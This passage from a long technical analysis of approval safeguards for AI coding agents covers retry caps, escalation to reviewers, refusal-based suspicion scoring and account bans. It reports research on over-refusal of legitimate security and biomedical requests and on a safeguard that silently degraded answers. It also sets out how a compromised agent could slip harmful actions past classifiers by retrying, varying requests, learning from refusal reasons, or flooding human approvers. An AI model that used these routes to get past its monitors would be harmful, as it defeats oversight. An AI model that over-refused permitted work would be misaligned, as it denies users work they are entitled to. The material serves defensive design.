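| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 17% | 42.8% | 97.6% |
| Auto mode, synthetic data theft | 5.7% | 16.1% | 69.1% |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | 29.5% | 90.3% |
| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks after the changes | 7% | 19.6% | 76.6% |
| Codex, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 26.4% | 64.0% |
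| Codex, planted instructions | 0.7% | 2.1% | 6.8% |

The last column uses 20 attempts for Claude Code and 10 for Codex. The tests differ too much to rank the two products, but the caps have a similar effect in both. A limit of three in a row roughly triples a low miss rate. The overall limits allow so many attempts that, in five of the six rows, a harmful action would more likely than not get through.

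Codex's reviewer probably has a false block rate close to 0.9%, since it approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved themselves. At that rate, the probability of three false blocks in a row would be about 7 in 10 million if they were independent.

### Why the attempts are not independent

All of these percentages assume that one verdict has no bearing on the next. That is wrong for harmful and harmless proposals alike.

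Anthropic examined the harmful actions that auto mode had missed and found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The user's message stays in the transcript, so it would mislead the classifier as easily on a second attempt as on the first. In a session without such a message, the classifier might block the same action every time.

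Retrying helps an agent less when the misses are concentrated in this way. If the classifier approves the same 17% of dangerous actions every time, the cumulative pass rate stays at 17% under any cap. If each attempt is independent, the rate rises to 42.8% at three blocks and 97.6% at 20. The true rate for an agent that does not learn from its rejections lies somewhere between these extremes. That range is narrow enough to be useful at three blocks, but at 20 it is too wide to show much about what the limit achieves.

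Language models are also fairly consistent when given the same request again. Kodathala and colleagues asked each of their 15 model approvers for three verdicts on every test item, with the usual randomness switched on. For every model, the three verdicts agreed on at least 91% of the items. A proposer therefore gains much less from repeating a request exactly than from changing it, and changed requests are the main danger.

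An agent that learns from rejections can exceed these ranges, especially if each denial comes with an explanation. By September 2026, most Claude Code sessions returned only a fixed sentence after a block. According to later documentation, they return the name of the rule that the classifier matched. Giving less detail helps a harmful agent less, but it also makes it harder for a harmless agent to learn what was wrong and make an acceptable proposal.

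The classifier may have no record of its own rejections. Auto mode reports a block to the agent in the same form as tool output, and Anthropic removes tool output from the classifier's input so that text planted in a file or web page cannot influence its decisions. On this description, the input shows that the agent tried something similar earlier but not that the classifier blocked it, so only the counter records the rejection.

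False blocks cluster as well. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. If it has no information that a company's file storage provider is trusted, it may treat every harmless upload as data theft. Suppose that the first false block still has a probability of 0.4%, but that after each one there is a 50% chance that the next action will be falsely blocked too. The chance of three in a row, starting at any given action, is then 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 1,000. That is more than 15,000 times the chance if blocks were independent, and an agent that works all day would reach the limit regularly.

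Three blocks in a row are therefore much weaker evidence of a harmful agent than the figure of 6.4 in 100 million implies. They justify asking the user, who can supply the missing information and add the company's storage to the trusted list, but they would not justify a ban.

### Flooding an approver with requests

A cap matters most when a person approves requests and the agent can make them without limit. Kodathala and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a compromised agent that sent up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. Their reference defence shows the user one pending request per session, merges identical retries, allows six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three denials.

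The attack succeeded in every trial with these limits off and in 45% to 60% of trials with them on. Each policy setting had only 20 trials, so that range is 9 to 12 successes. The 95% interval for the default policy is 39% to 78%.

The simulated approver read the main fields of each request and missed suspicious details at rates the researchers had assumed. For example, it missed a changed name in an email address 20% of the time and a plainly different web host 5% of the time. At a miss rate of 20%, three independent attempts have a 48.8% chance of at least one success, and 30 attempts have a 99.9% chance. The measured results roughly match this arithmetic. The experiment therefore tests whether the limits work as designed, and the remaining success rate follows from the assumed miss rates. With a 2% miss rate, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 5.9%.

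Of the four limits, the lockout was probably the most effective, because it is the only one that caps the total number of attempts. A limit of six calls a minute would let all 30 requests through in five minutes, and would allow 8,640 in a day. Merging identical retries has no effect on 30 different requests. Showing one request at a time prevents a pile of prompts that the user might clear without reading, but the next prompt appears as soon as the user has dealt with the last.

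The experiment also shows why an audit should measure outcomes as well as check that limits exist. In a separate set of tests, Kodathala and colleagues list flooding among the attacks that their defence blocks, but about half of the floods still succeeded against an approver who makes mistakes. They recommend capping pending requests and imposing a lockout after repeated denials, while accepting that this only reduces the attacker's chances.

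Many agents lack even these limits. The same researchers examined ten runtimes, which are frameworks for building and running agents, and could measure flooding in seven. These were the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno, Pydantic AI, AutoGen AgentChat and the Python kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. None of the seven capped or slowed approval requests within a run. In the five that can pause an agent while it waits for approval, a single turn produced 20 pending requests. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which the researchers tested separately and considered the strongest outside design, opened 50 requests and left rate limiting to whoever deploys it.

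These results describe the frameworks' default behavior, and a developer can add a counter. The researchers did not run Claude Code or Codex, so the audit neither confirms nor contradicts the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

### Lessons from login systems

A password check is also a filter, and a wrong guess is a rejected attempt. In its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, requires services that check passwords to limit failed attempts. An earlier edition set the upper limit at 100, according to *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), a request that an anonymous user sent to ARIN, a North American registry of internet addresses.

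Login systems can allow 100 failures where coding agents allow three because a single guess is so unlikely to succeed. For a random six-digit code, 100 different guesses have a 0.01% chance of including the right one. Common passwords are easier to guess, so services keep a blocklist of them. NIST says this list should cover the passwords an attacker would try before reaching the attempt limit, and that a much longer list adds little. This applies the inverted cap formula, in which the cap determines how strong the filter has to be.

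Some limits apply to a period instead. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a security checklist for web applications, allows at most 100 failed attempts per hour on one account. That adds up to 876,000 guesses in a year, which would include a fixed six-digit code 88% of the time. An hourly limit therefore needs either a secret with far more possible values or a second limit over a longer period.

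A lockout also lets anyone who knows a username shut out the account's owner by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. For this reason, most automatic lockouts end by themselves, according to CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a NIST requirement for protecting sensitive information. Instead of locking the account, an organisation may delay the next attempt or notify an administrator. The user who wrote to ARIN objected to locking accounts after five failures, and proposed a puzzle that is hard for software to solve or a wait that grows with each failure.

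Increasing the wait after each failure delays attackers much more than people who mistype their passwords. Suppose the wait starts at one second and doubles after every failure. Someone who mistypes a password three times waits seven seconds in total. An attacker waits 17 minutes over ten failures and about 12 days over 20. The account's owner would still face a long wait after an attack, unless the system also provides another way in.

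Agents can have the same problem. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page might cause an agent to make several forbidden proposals in a row, and the cap would then halt the owner's work. Halting is better than carrying out the instructions, but it should be easy to undo. In Claude Code the user can resume by approving the action in the prompt or switching modes, and in Codex by sending a new message. A lockout that only an administrator could lift would give the outsider much more power to disrupt the owner's work.

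Caps work less well against repeated login prompts on a phone, because a single careless tap can let an attacker in. Many services therefore use number matching, in which the login screen shows a number that the owner must type into the phone. An owner who did not start the login has no number to enter. This lowers the miss rate of each prompt but not the number of prompts.

Number matching does not carry over directly to agents, because the owner did start the agent's session and a compromised agent could display whatever the owner has to type. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a related method, in which the user approves an action by relaying a one-time code that is not tied to that action. Flooding succeeded in 65% to 70% of trials, slightly more often than with the other designs, because relaying the code added another prompt.

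## Escalating after repeated refusals

A retry cap sets when ordinary review ends. The system then often escalates, passing the proposer or the latest proposal to a different or stricter reviewer. The designer has to decide how much evidence should trigger escalation, who reviews next, and what to tell the proposer about the refusals.

### How refusals add up as evidence

Suppose that one proposer in 10,000 is malicious, and that the filter refuses malicious proposers 90% of the time and honest ones 1% of the time. Bayes' rule turns these rates into the chance that someone with several refusals is malicious. It is simplest in terms of odds:

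odds after the refusals = odds before × (chance of these refusals if malicious / chance if honest)

Before any refusal, the odds that a proposer is malicious are 1 to 9,999. Each refusal is 90 times as likely for a malicious proposer as for an honest one. If refusals are independent, three of them multiply the odds by 90³, or 729,000, to about 73 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%.

That conclusion no longer holds if honest refusals cluster, as false blocks do in Claude Code. If an honest proposer has a 50% chance of being refused again after each refusal, the chance of three in a row rises from one in a million to 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. Three refusals are then only 292 times as likely from a malicious proposer as from an honest one, and the chance that this proposer is malicious is 2.8%.

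| Refusals in a row | Chance of malice, independent refusals | Chance of malice, honest refusals repeat half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 44.8% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 2.8% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 8.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 64.1% |

In a population of a million, 100 people are malicious, and 73 of them are refused on their first three requests. About one honest person is too if refusals are independent, but about 2,500 are if refusals cluster in the same people. Escalation would then affect about 34 honest people for every malicious one, which may be acceptable if it means a quick second look but not if it means losing an account.

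A provider can estimate the repeat rate from its own logs without knowing who is malicious. In this example, more than 99% of the people with one refusal are honest, so the share of all people with one refusal who get a second refusal is almost exactly the repeat rate for honest people.

### A sequential test

Most proposers get a mixture of refusals and approvals, and a simple count of refusals ignores the approvals. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, uses both. It keeps a running score and updates it after each outcome. To get the update, divide the outcome's probability if the proposer is malicious by its probability if the proposer is honest, then take the natural logarithm. With the rates above, a refusal adds ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.50, and an approval adds ln(0.10/0.99), or −2.29.

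The test decides that the proposer is malicious when the score reaches an upper threshold a, and honest when it falls to a lower threshold b. Between the two, it waits for the next proposal. *DKVE* (2026), a paper on validating encryption keys, gives the standard formulas:

a = ln((1 − β) / α)

b = ln(β / (1 − α))

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of flagging an honest proposer, and β is the highest acceptable chance of clearing a malicious one. The test is attractive because it minimises the expected number of observations needed to reach a decision (*Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, 2026).

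Because malicious proposers are rare, α has to be very small. With β at 5% and α at 0.1%, the test would flag 95 of the 100 malicious people in a million, but also about 1,000 honest ones. Lowering α to one in 100,000 would reduce the number of honest people flagged to about ten, and sets the thresholds at 11.46 and −3.00. Three refusals in a row score 13.5 and trigger escalation. If the proposer has also had one approval, the score is only 11.2, and it takes a fourth refusal to trigger escalation.

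Two approvals at the start bring the score to −4.6, which ends the test and clears the proposer. A service that people use for years has to restart the test, because someone may turn malicious later, or may be malicious from the start but begin with harmless requests. Every restart adds another chance of wrongly flagging someone.

Network security has used this method for two decades. A computer that scans a network for weak points tries many addresses where nothing answers, so its connections fail much more often than a normal visitor's. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a sequential test that treats those failures as evidence of scanning. In practice, the detector needed only four or five connection attempts, far fewer than earlier methods. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Jung, Schechter and Berger,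 2004) explains the test's advantage over a fixed limit on failures, which may miss slow scanning, wait too long or raise needless alarms. The sequential test uses more observations when the evidence is weak and fewer when it is strong.

The scores are accurate only if the rates used to calculate them are. If only one in five of a malicious person's proposals is harmful and the rest are ordinary work, the filter refuses 18.8% of that person's proposals instead of 90%. A refusal should then add 2.93 and an approval should subtract only 0.20, so about 15 approvals cancel a refusal, compared with two under the original scores.

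Clustering requires a correction too. If an honest refusal has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the second and later refusals in a run each add only ln(0.90/0.50), or 0.59. The test then escalates after 13 refusals in a row instead of three.

### Why honest refusals cluster

Filters react to subject matter, and people's work tends to keep them on one subject. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to three language models from 2024 while defending computer systems in a US national competition. All the requests were legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none about reading logs. If each hardening request had an independent 43.8% chance of refusal, a student working only on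 hardening would get three refusals in a row 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% at the average rate.

Campbell and colleagues also looked at the ten requests closest in meaning to each one. The models had refused 32.7% of these neighbours when the request itself was refused, compared with 12.3% when it was not. They also refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the student was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. An honest person who naturally responds to a refusal by explaining that they are authorised may therefore prompt another refusal.

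Newer models show similar patterns in biology and medicine. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biological research prompts in 91.7% of trials (12 prompts, five trials each). That is about the rate assumed above for malicious proposers, so a monitor would learn nothing about a biologist's intentions from this model's refusal. Models from several other companies refused almost none of the prompts in the same test.

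Clinicians can face repeated refusals even when a model rarely refuses overall. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test built from conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused only 10 of 610 conversations. Those refusals mostly involved psychiatric medication and requests about patient care written in a clinician's voice, and they recurred when researchers resubmitted the conversations. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight medical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On one benchmark of rare diseases, Fable 5 refused nearly every case of inborn metabolic disease but answered many more cases of autoimmune disease in adults. A specialist in metabolic disease would have looked like a persistent offender to a system that counts refusals. Those tests predate Anthropic's August 2026 update of its biology classifier.

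A single request can also lead to repeated refusals if it stays in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and earlier messages. A user who returns to Fable 5 after a block may therefore trigger the same safeguard again because the original request is still there. Refusals of benign requests can also rise for many users at once when a provider changes a filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* warned that a new classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A monitor that still used the old refusal rates as its baseline would count the extra refusals as evidence against the users.

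One remedy is to assume different refusal rates for different kinds of work. If someone's honest requests would be refused 43.8% of the time, each refusal is only about twice as likely from a malicious user as from an honest one, rather than 90 times as likely. Providers can also check who people are. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes verification programmes for security work and for life-science organisations, and classifiers that use "account trust signals".

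Refusals cluster for both malicious and honest users because a person who wants one forbidden thing keeps asking about it. The number of refusals is therefore a poor way to distinguish a malware analyst from a malware author. How their requests change after a refusal may be more revealing, but a reviewer has to read the whole series to judge that.

### Choosing the next reviewer

Escalation helps only if the next reviewer gets right what the first gets wrong. How much it helps also depends on the second reviewer's powers. Let q be the first reviewer's miss rate. If both reviewers must approve, the combined miss rate is q × s, where s is the chance that the second accepts a harmful proposal that the first accepted. If the second can overrule a refusal, the miss rate is

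q + (1 − q) × r

where r is the chance that the second accepts a harmful proposal that the first refused. Overruling can only add misses. Its benefit is that it reverses false blocks.

The slower stage of Claude Code's classifier can clear actions that the quick stage flagged. Anthropic's published error rates imply that it cleared about 11% of the overeager actions the quick stage had caught (r ≈ 0.11), but it also made false blocks much less common.

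When an agent's repeated blocks bring in the user, the user can usually overrule them. Anthropic's August 2026 study is the best available evidence on what such a reviewer might do. Its 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also published how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so readers can work out the rest of the comparison by subtraction.

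| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier had allowed, or 5%. Requiring their approval as well would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Letting them overrule the classifier would have been much worse, because they approved 85% of the commands it had blocked.

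These figures may be too pessimistic for a real escalation. A company was testing its own product in an artificial setting, and the testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what, saw ordinary permission prompts with nothing to set the dangerous one apart. A prompt that appears only after repeated blocks is rarer and can include the reason it appeared. Presentation seems to matter, since Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. Plans also contain more to disagree with, so this comparison is only suggestive.

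The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% to about 5% over long sessions, which suggests that habit is part of the problem. Other evidence supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rates for code written by GitHub Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points over time. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, the increases were similar for each agent, which fits a change in the reviewers better than an improvement in one product. However, the data are observational, and few reviewers allowed a direct comparison between agents. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were no more careful than others.

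Suppose a harmful action has an independent 11% chance of passing the classifier on each attempt. It then has a 29.5% chance of passing within the first three attempts. The table shows its overall chance of passing under different responses to the third straight block.

| Response to the third block | Further assumption | Gets through in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | Nobody restarts it | 29.5% |
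| Ask a second model | It misses 11%, independently of the first | 37.3% |
| Wait, then allow three more attempts | Same filter as before | 50.3% |
| Ask two people, who must both approve | Each approves 85%, independently | 80.9% |
| Ask the user | Approves 85%, like the testers | 89.7% |

The user is the natural choice for correcting false blocks, because the user knows which servers are trusted and what the task requires. But treating the user's answer as final is dangerous. When a Codex user overrides a denial, OpenAI sends the retry through the reviewer model again, which takes the approval into account but can still refuse if policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Anthropic similarly has hard denials for actions such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To carry out such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

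A second model can review commands quickly and does not tire, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes if it has the same information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the reviewer read only the dialogue, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When the reviewer saw what each command changed in an isolated copy of the workspace, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%.

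The same change also helped inside Claude Code, where replacing auto mode's classifier with the reviewer that saw effects cut harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9%, although Wu and colleagues ran both with an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own. The reviewer's strength matters too, since seeing the effects cut a weaker model's false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% but did not reduce harm. A stronger model with new evidence therefore looks like a better second reviewer than another model reading the same transcript. The benchmark did not include attackers who adapted to the method. A trial run also cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so the researchers disconnected the copy from the network.

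**A second person** who has not spent the session approving harmless prompts brings fresh attention, but the gain is probably limited. In Anthropic's figures, testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so two inattentive reviewers would still miss many of them. A specialist who handles only escalated cases might do much better, but would be slower and more expensive.

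**Stopping the task** prevents further attempts without relying on anyone's judgement, and makes the most sense when nobody is available to review. Agents may not stop on their own. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under strict system restrictions. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong answers, and early stops were less common. Seven of the tasks had no permitted solution, so the best an agent could do was stop and say so. Stopping sets honest users back when the block was a mistake, especially in a long task with no saved state.

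**A waiting period** slows the attempts and gives someone time to look at them, but a proposer who returns to the same filter has the same chance of success on each attempt. In the table, a second wait and three more attempts would raise the overall chance of success from 50.3% to 65.0%. Waiting works best as a temporary measure until a reviewer is available.

Chat products can also pass the request to a less capable model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request about offensive computer security, Anthropic by default reruns it on Claude Opus 4.8, and most blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice about the switch. An honest user gets an answer straight away, while a malicious one gets help only from a weaker model with its own safeguards. The switch happens after the first refusal, so Anthropic doesn't have to draw any conclusion about the user.

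### What the reviewer should see

An escalated prompt that shows only the latest proposal omits the reason for the escalation. In the earlier example, an agent tried to delete `data.csv` with three different commands. A reviewer who sees only the last one, `find /home/ana/project -name data.csv -delete`, may take it for routine cleanup. The history shows that this is the agent's third attempt to delete the file, and that the approver had refused because no other copy exists.

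Even a single command may not show what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the paper's 290 user reports about agents and files, 31 involved approval prompts that gave too little information.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much more information helps people judge an agent's requests. Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful and six harmless requests, using one of four displays. In one of the paper's examples, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

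| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact call, user's original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people saw each display, and half of the requests were harmful, which probably kept them more alert than people in ordinary work. Even with the best display, people missed 24.2% of the harmful requests. That display also took twice as long to read as the short description, which is reasonable for a rare escalation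 but not for every prompt.

The record that goes to the reviewer should come from the system that enforces the decisions. A persuasive agent could otherwise present its earlier attempts as mistakes or claim that the user had already agreed. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its classifier's input for this reason, and found that adding them back along with tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A useful record would list

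- the user's original instruction and restrictions, word for word
- the pending action and its expected effect
- each earlier attempt at the same outcome, with the reason for refusal
- anything relevant that has changed since the last refusal

The history can also bias a reviewer. If all three refusals came from one misunderstanding, such as an unlisted file server, they amount to one piece of evidence. A reviewer can see this from the reasons for the refusals, but not from a count alone. Hossain and colleagues showed their volunteers logs of the agent's steps, so we can't tell from their study how people respond to a list of refused attempts.

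The reviewer also needs more than two possible answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests separate options for denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. In the example, Ana might refuse the `find` command but allow the agent to move the file to a backup folder. Or she might forbid any change to the data, which would save her from refusing a fourth command.

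### What to tell the proposer

Explaining a denial helps an honest proposer make an acceptable proposal. Codex returns the reviewer's reasoning with each denial, and Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. They do not compare this with denials given without a reason, so the figure does not show how much the explanation helped. In the *LEANGUARD* tests, agents recovered more often when the guardrail explained its denials than when it did not.

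The instruction OpenAI attaches to each denial bans workarounds but lets Codex continue with a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Wu and colleagues use a similar instruction, and two of their cases show it working. In one, the reviewer blocked a deployment tool because it would overwrite source code, and the agent copied the files itself. In the other, the reviewer blocked a database update that would delete data, and the agent made a backup and ran only the part of the update it needed.

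Agents seem to respect a refusal when they can recognise it as one. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents ask before acting, no model took the denied action in any of 268 episodes. The true rate could still be as high as 1.4%, and avoiding one action is easier than giving up the outcome it would have achieved. Davidovich and colleagues' agents received only ordinary system errors. Some retried, some looked for another route and some gave up. The two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the message, but an agent that sees only an error has little reason to treat it as its owner's decision.

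System designers can also tell agents in advance how to handle a denial. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, has one setting in which the agent asks the user and another in which it looks for a way to avoid the forbidden resource. A compromised agent can ignore these instructions and use the reason for the refusal to improve its next attempt.

A low cap on attempts limits how much a proposer can gain by learning from refusals. In the earlier example of a proposer that learns, the miss rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each refusal. Over three attempts, the cumulative pass rate is 5.9%, compared with 3.0% without learning, a much smaller gap than over ten attempts. A system that escalates after three refusals can therefore explain its refusals more fully than one that allows many attempts.

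An agent can learn what would be acceptable from a reason for refusal such as "the user has not agreed to delete the only copy." A classifier's confidence score or a list of the words that triggered the refusal mainly shows how close the proposal came to passing. The full record can go to the owner or the next reviewer, who needs it to judge the case, while the agent receives only the part that helps it revise the proposal.

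Hiding the refusal gives a persistent proposer the least information, but it also misleads honest users. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that, without notifying the user, made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). An honest researcher could have received poor answers with no way to know that a safeguard was responsible. After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguard visible in June 2026 and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. When refusals are visible, users who are wrongly refused can at least report the error or apply for verified access.

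## Tracking and sanctioning accounts across conversations

Caps and escalation usually work within one task or session. A user who is refused in one conversation can open another, where the filter has no record of the refusal. AI companies therefore also use account-level enforcement, which means keeping a record for each account and using it to decide on warnings, restrictions and bans. A banned user loses the account as well as the refused attempt.

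### From a flagged conversation to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company usually enforces its rules on ChatGPT. Automated systems flag conversations that may break the rules. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and looks for patterns in the account's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may also ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, so it does not report most bans to them.

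OpenAI records "strikes" over time against accounts in its monitoring for computer security, according to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, its system card for a coding model released in February 2026. A fast classifier first picks out material about security, and a slower reasoning model then classifies it as low-risk, high-risk or harmful. Experts review the accounts that cause concern.

The test results show why a person should review a strike before it leads to a ban. On a set of deliberately hard examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in the high-risk or harmful categories. For the coding model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI says it accepted many false flags to miss fewer dangerous exchanges. Ordinary traffic contains easier cases but also far fewer violations, so these figures do not show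 what share of everyday flags are wrong.

OpenAI also has several sanctions short of a full ban, some of which apply only to particular products or models. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the developer guides *Safety checks*, *Cybersecurity checks* and *Cyber Safety*.

| Sanction | When OpenAI uses it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed answers | A user may be breaking the rules | The answer passes an extra check |
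| Weaker model | An account shows signs of risky security work | The user joins a trusted-access programme |
| Stricter refusals | OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high risk | Not stated |
| Error and warning email | An organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests | The requests stop |
| Temporary loss of access | Suspicious security activity passes a threshold | A seven-day period ends, or support restores access sooner |
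| Block on one end user | OpenAI is highly confident of a violation | OpenAI cannot currently lift it |
| Loss of a model for the whole organisation | High-risk requests continue after a warning, usually for seven days | Not stated |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company may similarly warn users, suspend them or end their access, and that banned users can ask for a review.

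### What the companies have disclosed

Besides these descriptions of policy, Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals every six months. The figures below for late 2025 come from the article *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. The rest come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the 2026 edition.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
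|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but the total also includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Without a breakdown by reason, readers cannot tell how many people lost an account for seeking help with weapons or hacking, or whether such use rose at the same rate.

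It also does not show how quickly Anthropic acts. The best evidence of that is a set of individual cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals, although Anthropic's safeguards confined the work to its weakest models. A politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month. Criminals used one stolen customer key for about three weeks. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show the typical delay.

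In another case, in May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had also blocked all the related exchanges, but the work was to take place at a military institute, and Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable. Anthropic alerted other AI companies and governments. It also banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator regained access within days.

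A sanction can also come after the harmful answer, when suspending the account prevents further requests but cannot take back the answer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, it did not notify the authorities.

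### The race between success and a ban

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, and that it fails and draws an immediate ban with probability d. Otherwise the proposer keeps the account and tries again under the same conditions. If P is the chance that success comes before a ban, then

P = s + (1 − s − d) × P

The first term covers success on this attempt. The second covers an attempt with no result, after which the chance is P again. Solving for P gives

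P = s / (s + d)

With s = 1% and d = 5%, the proposer succeeds before losing the account 16.7% of the time. Without bans, a proposer who never gave up would eventually succeed.

A failed attempt leads to a ban only if the monitor flags it, a reviewer reads the flag, and the reviewer finds a violation. If the monitor flagged 78% of attempts, reviewers read 10% of the flags, and 64% of those reviews ended in a ban, then d, the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban, would be about 5%. Hiring enough reviewers to read twice as many flags would then raise d far more than perfecting the monitor.

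A second account gives the proposer another chance. With m accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (d / (s + d))^m

For ten accounts, that is 83.8%. A proposer who replaces each banned account needs (s + d)/s accounts on average for a first success. Here that is six accounts, of which five are banned and one succeeds. Together they make 100 attempts on average, the same number one account would need if there were no bans. For someone with an unlimited supply of accounts, bans therefore add only the cost of the accounts.

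To keep the chance of success at or below 10%, a provider needs a ban rate d of at least 9% against a proposer with one account. Against a proposer with ten accounts, d has to be at least 94.4%, which means a ban after nearly every failure. If a better filter cut s to 0.1%, a ban rate of 9.4% would be enough against ten accounts. Bans therefore work best with a filter that is already strong.

Bans also disrupt long projects more than single questions. If a project needs three successes, the chance of getting all three before the first ban is 0.46%. But a proposer who saves the earlier answers can continue on a new account after each ban, and would need an average of 16 accounts to finish, 15 of which would be banned.

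All these figures assume that a ban takes effect at once. If the proposer makes k more attempts between the one that draws the ban and the moment the account closes, the chance of at least one success rises to

1 − (d / (s + d)) × (1 − s)^k

The table again uses s = 1% and d = 5%, for a person making ten attempts an hour and for software making one a minute.

| Delay before the ban | Ten attempts an hour | One attempt a minute |
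|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 16.7% |
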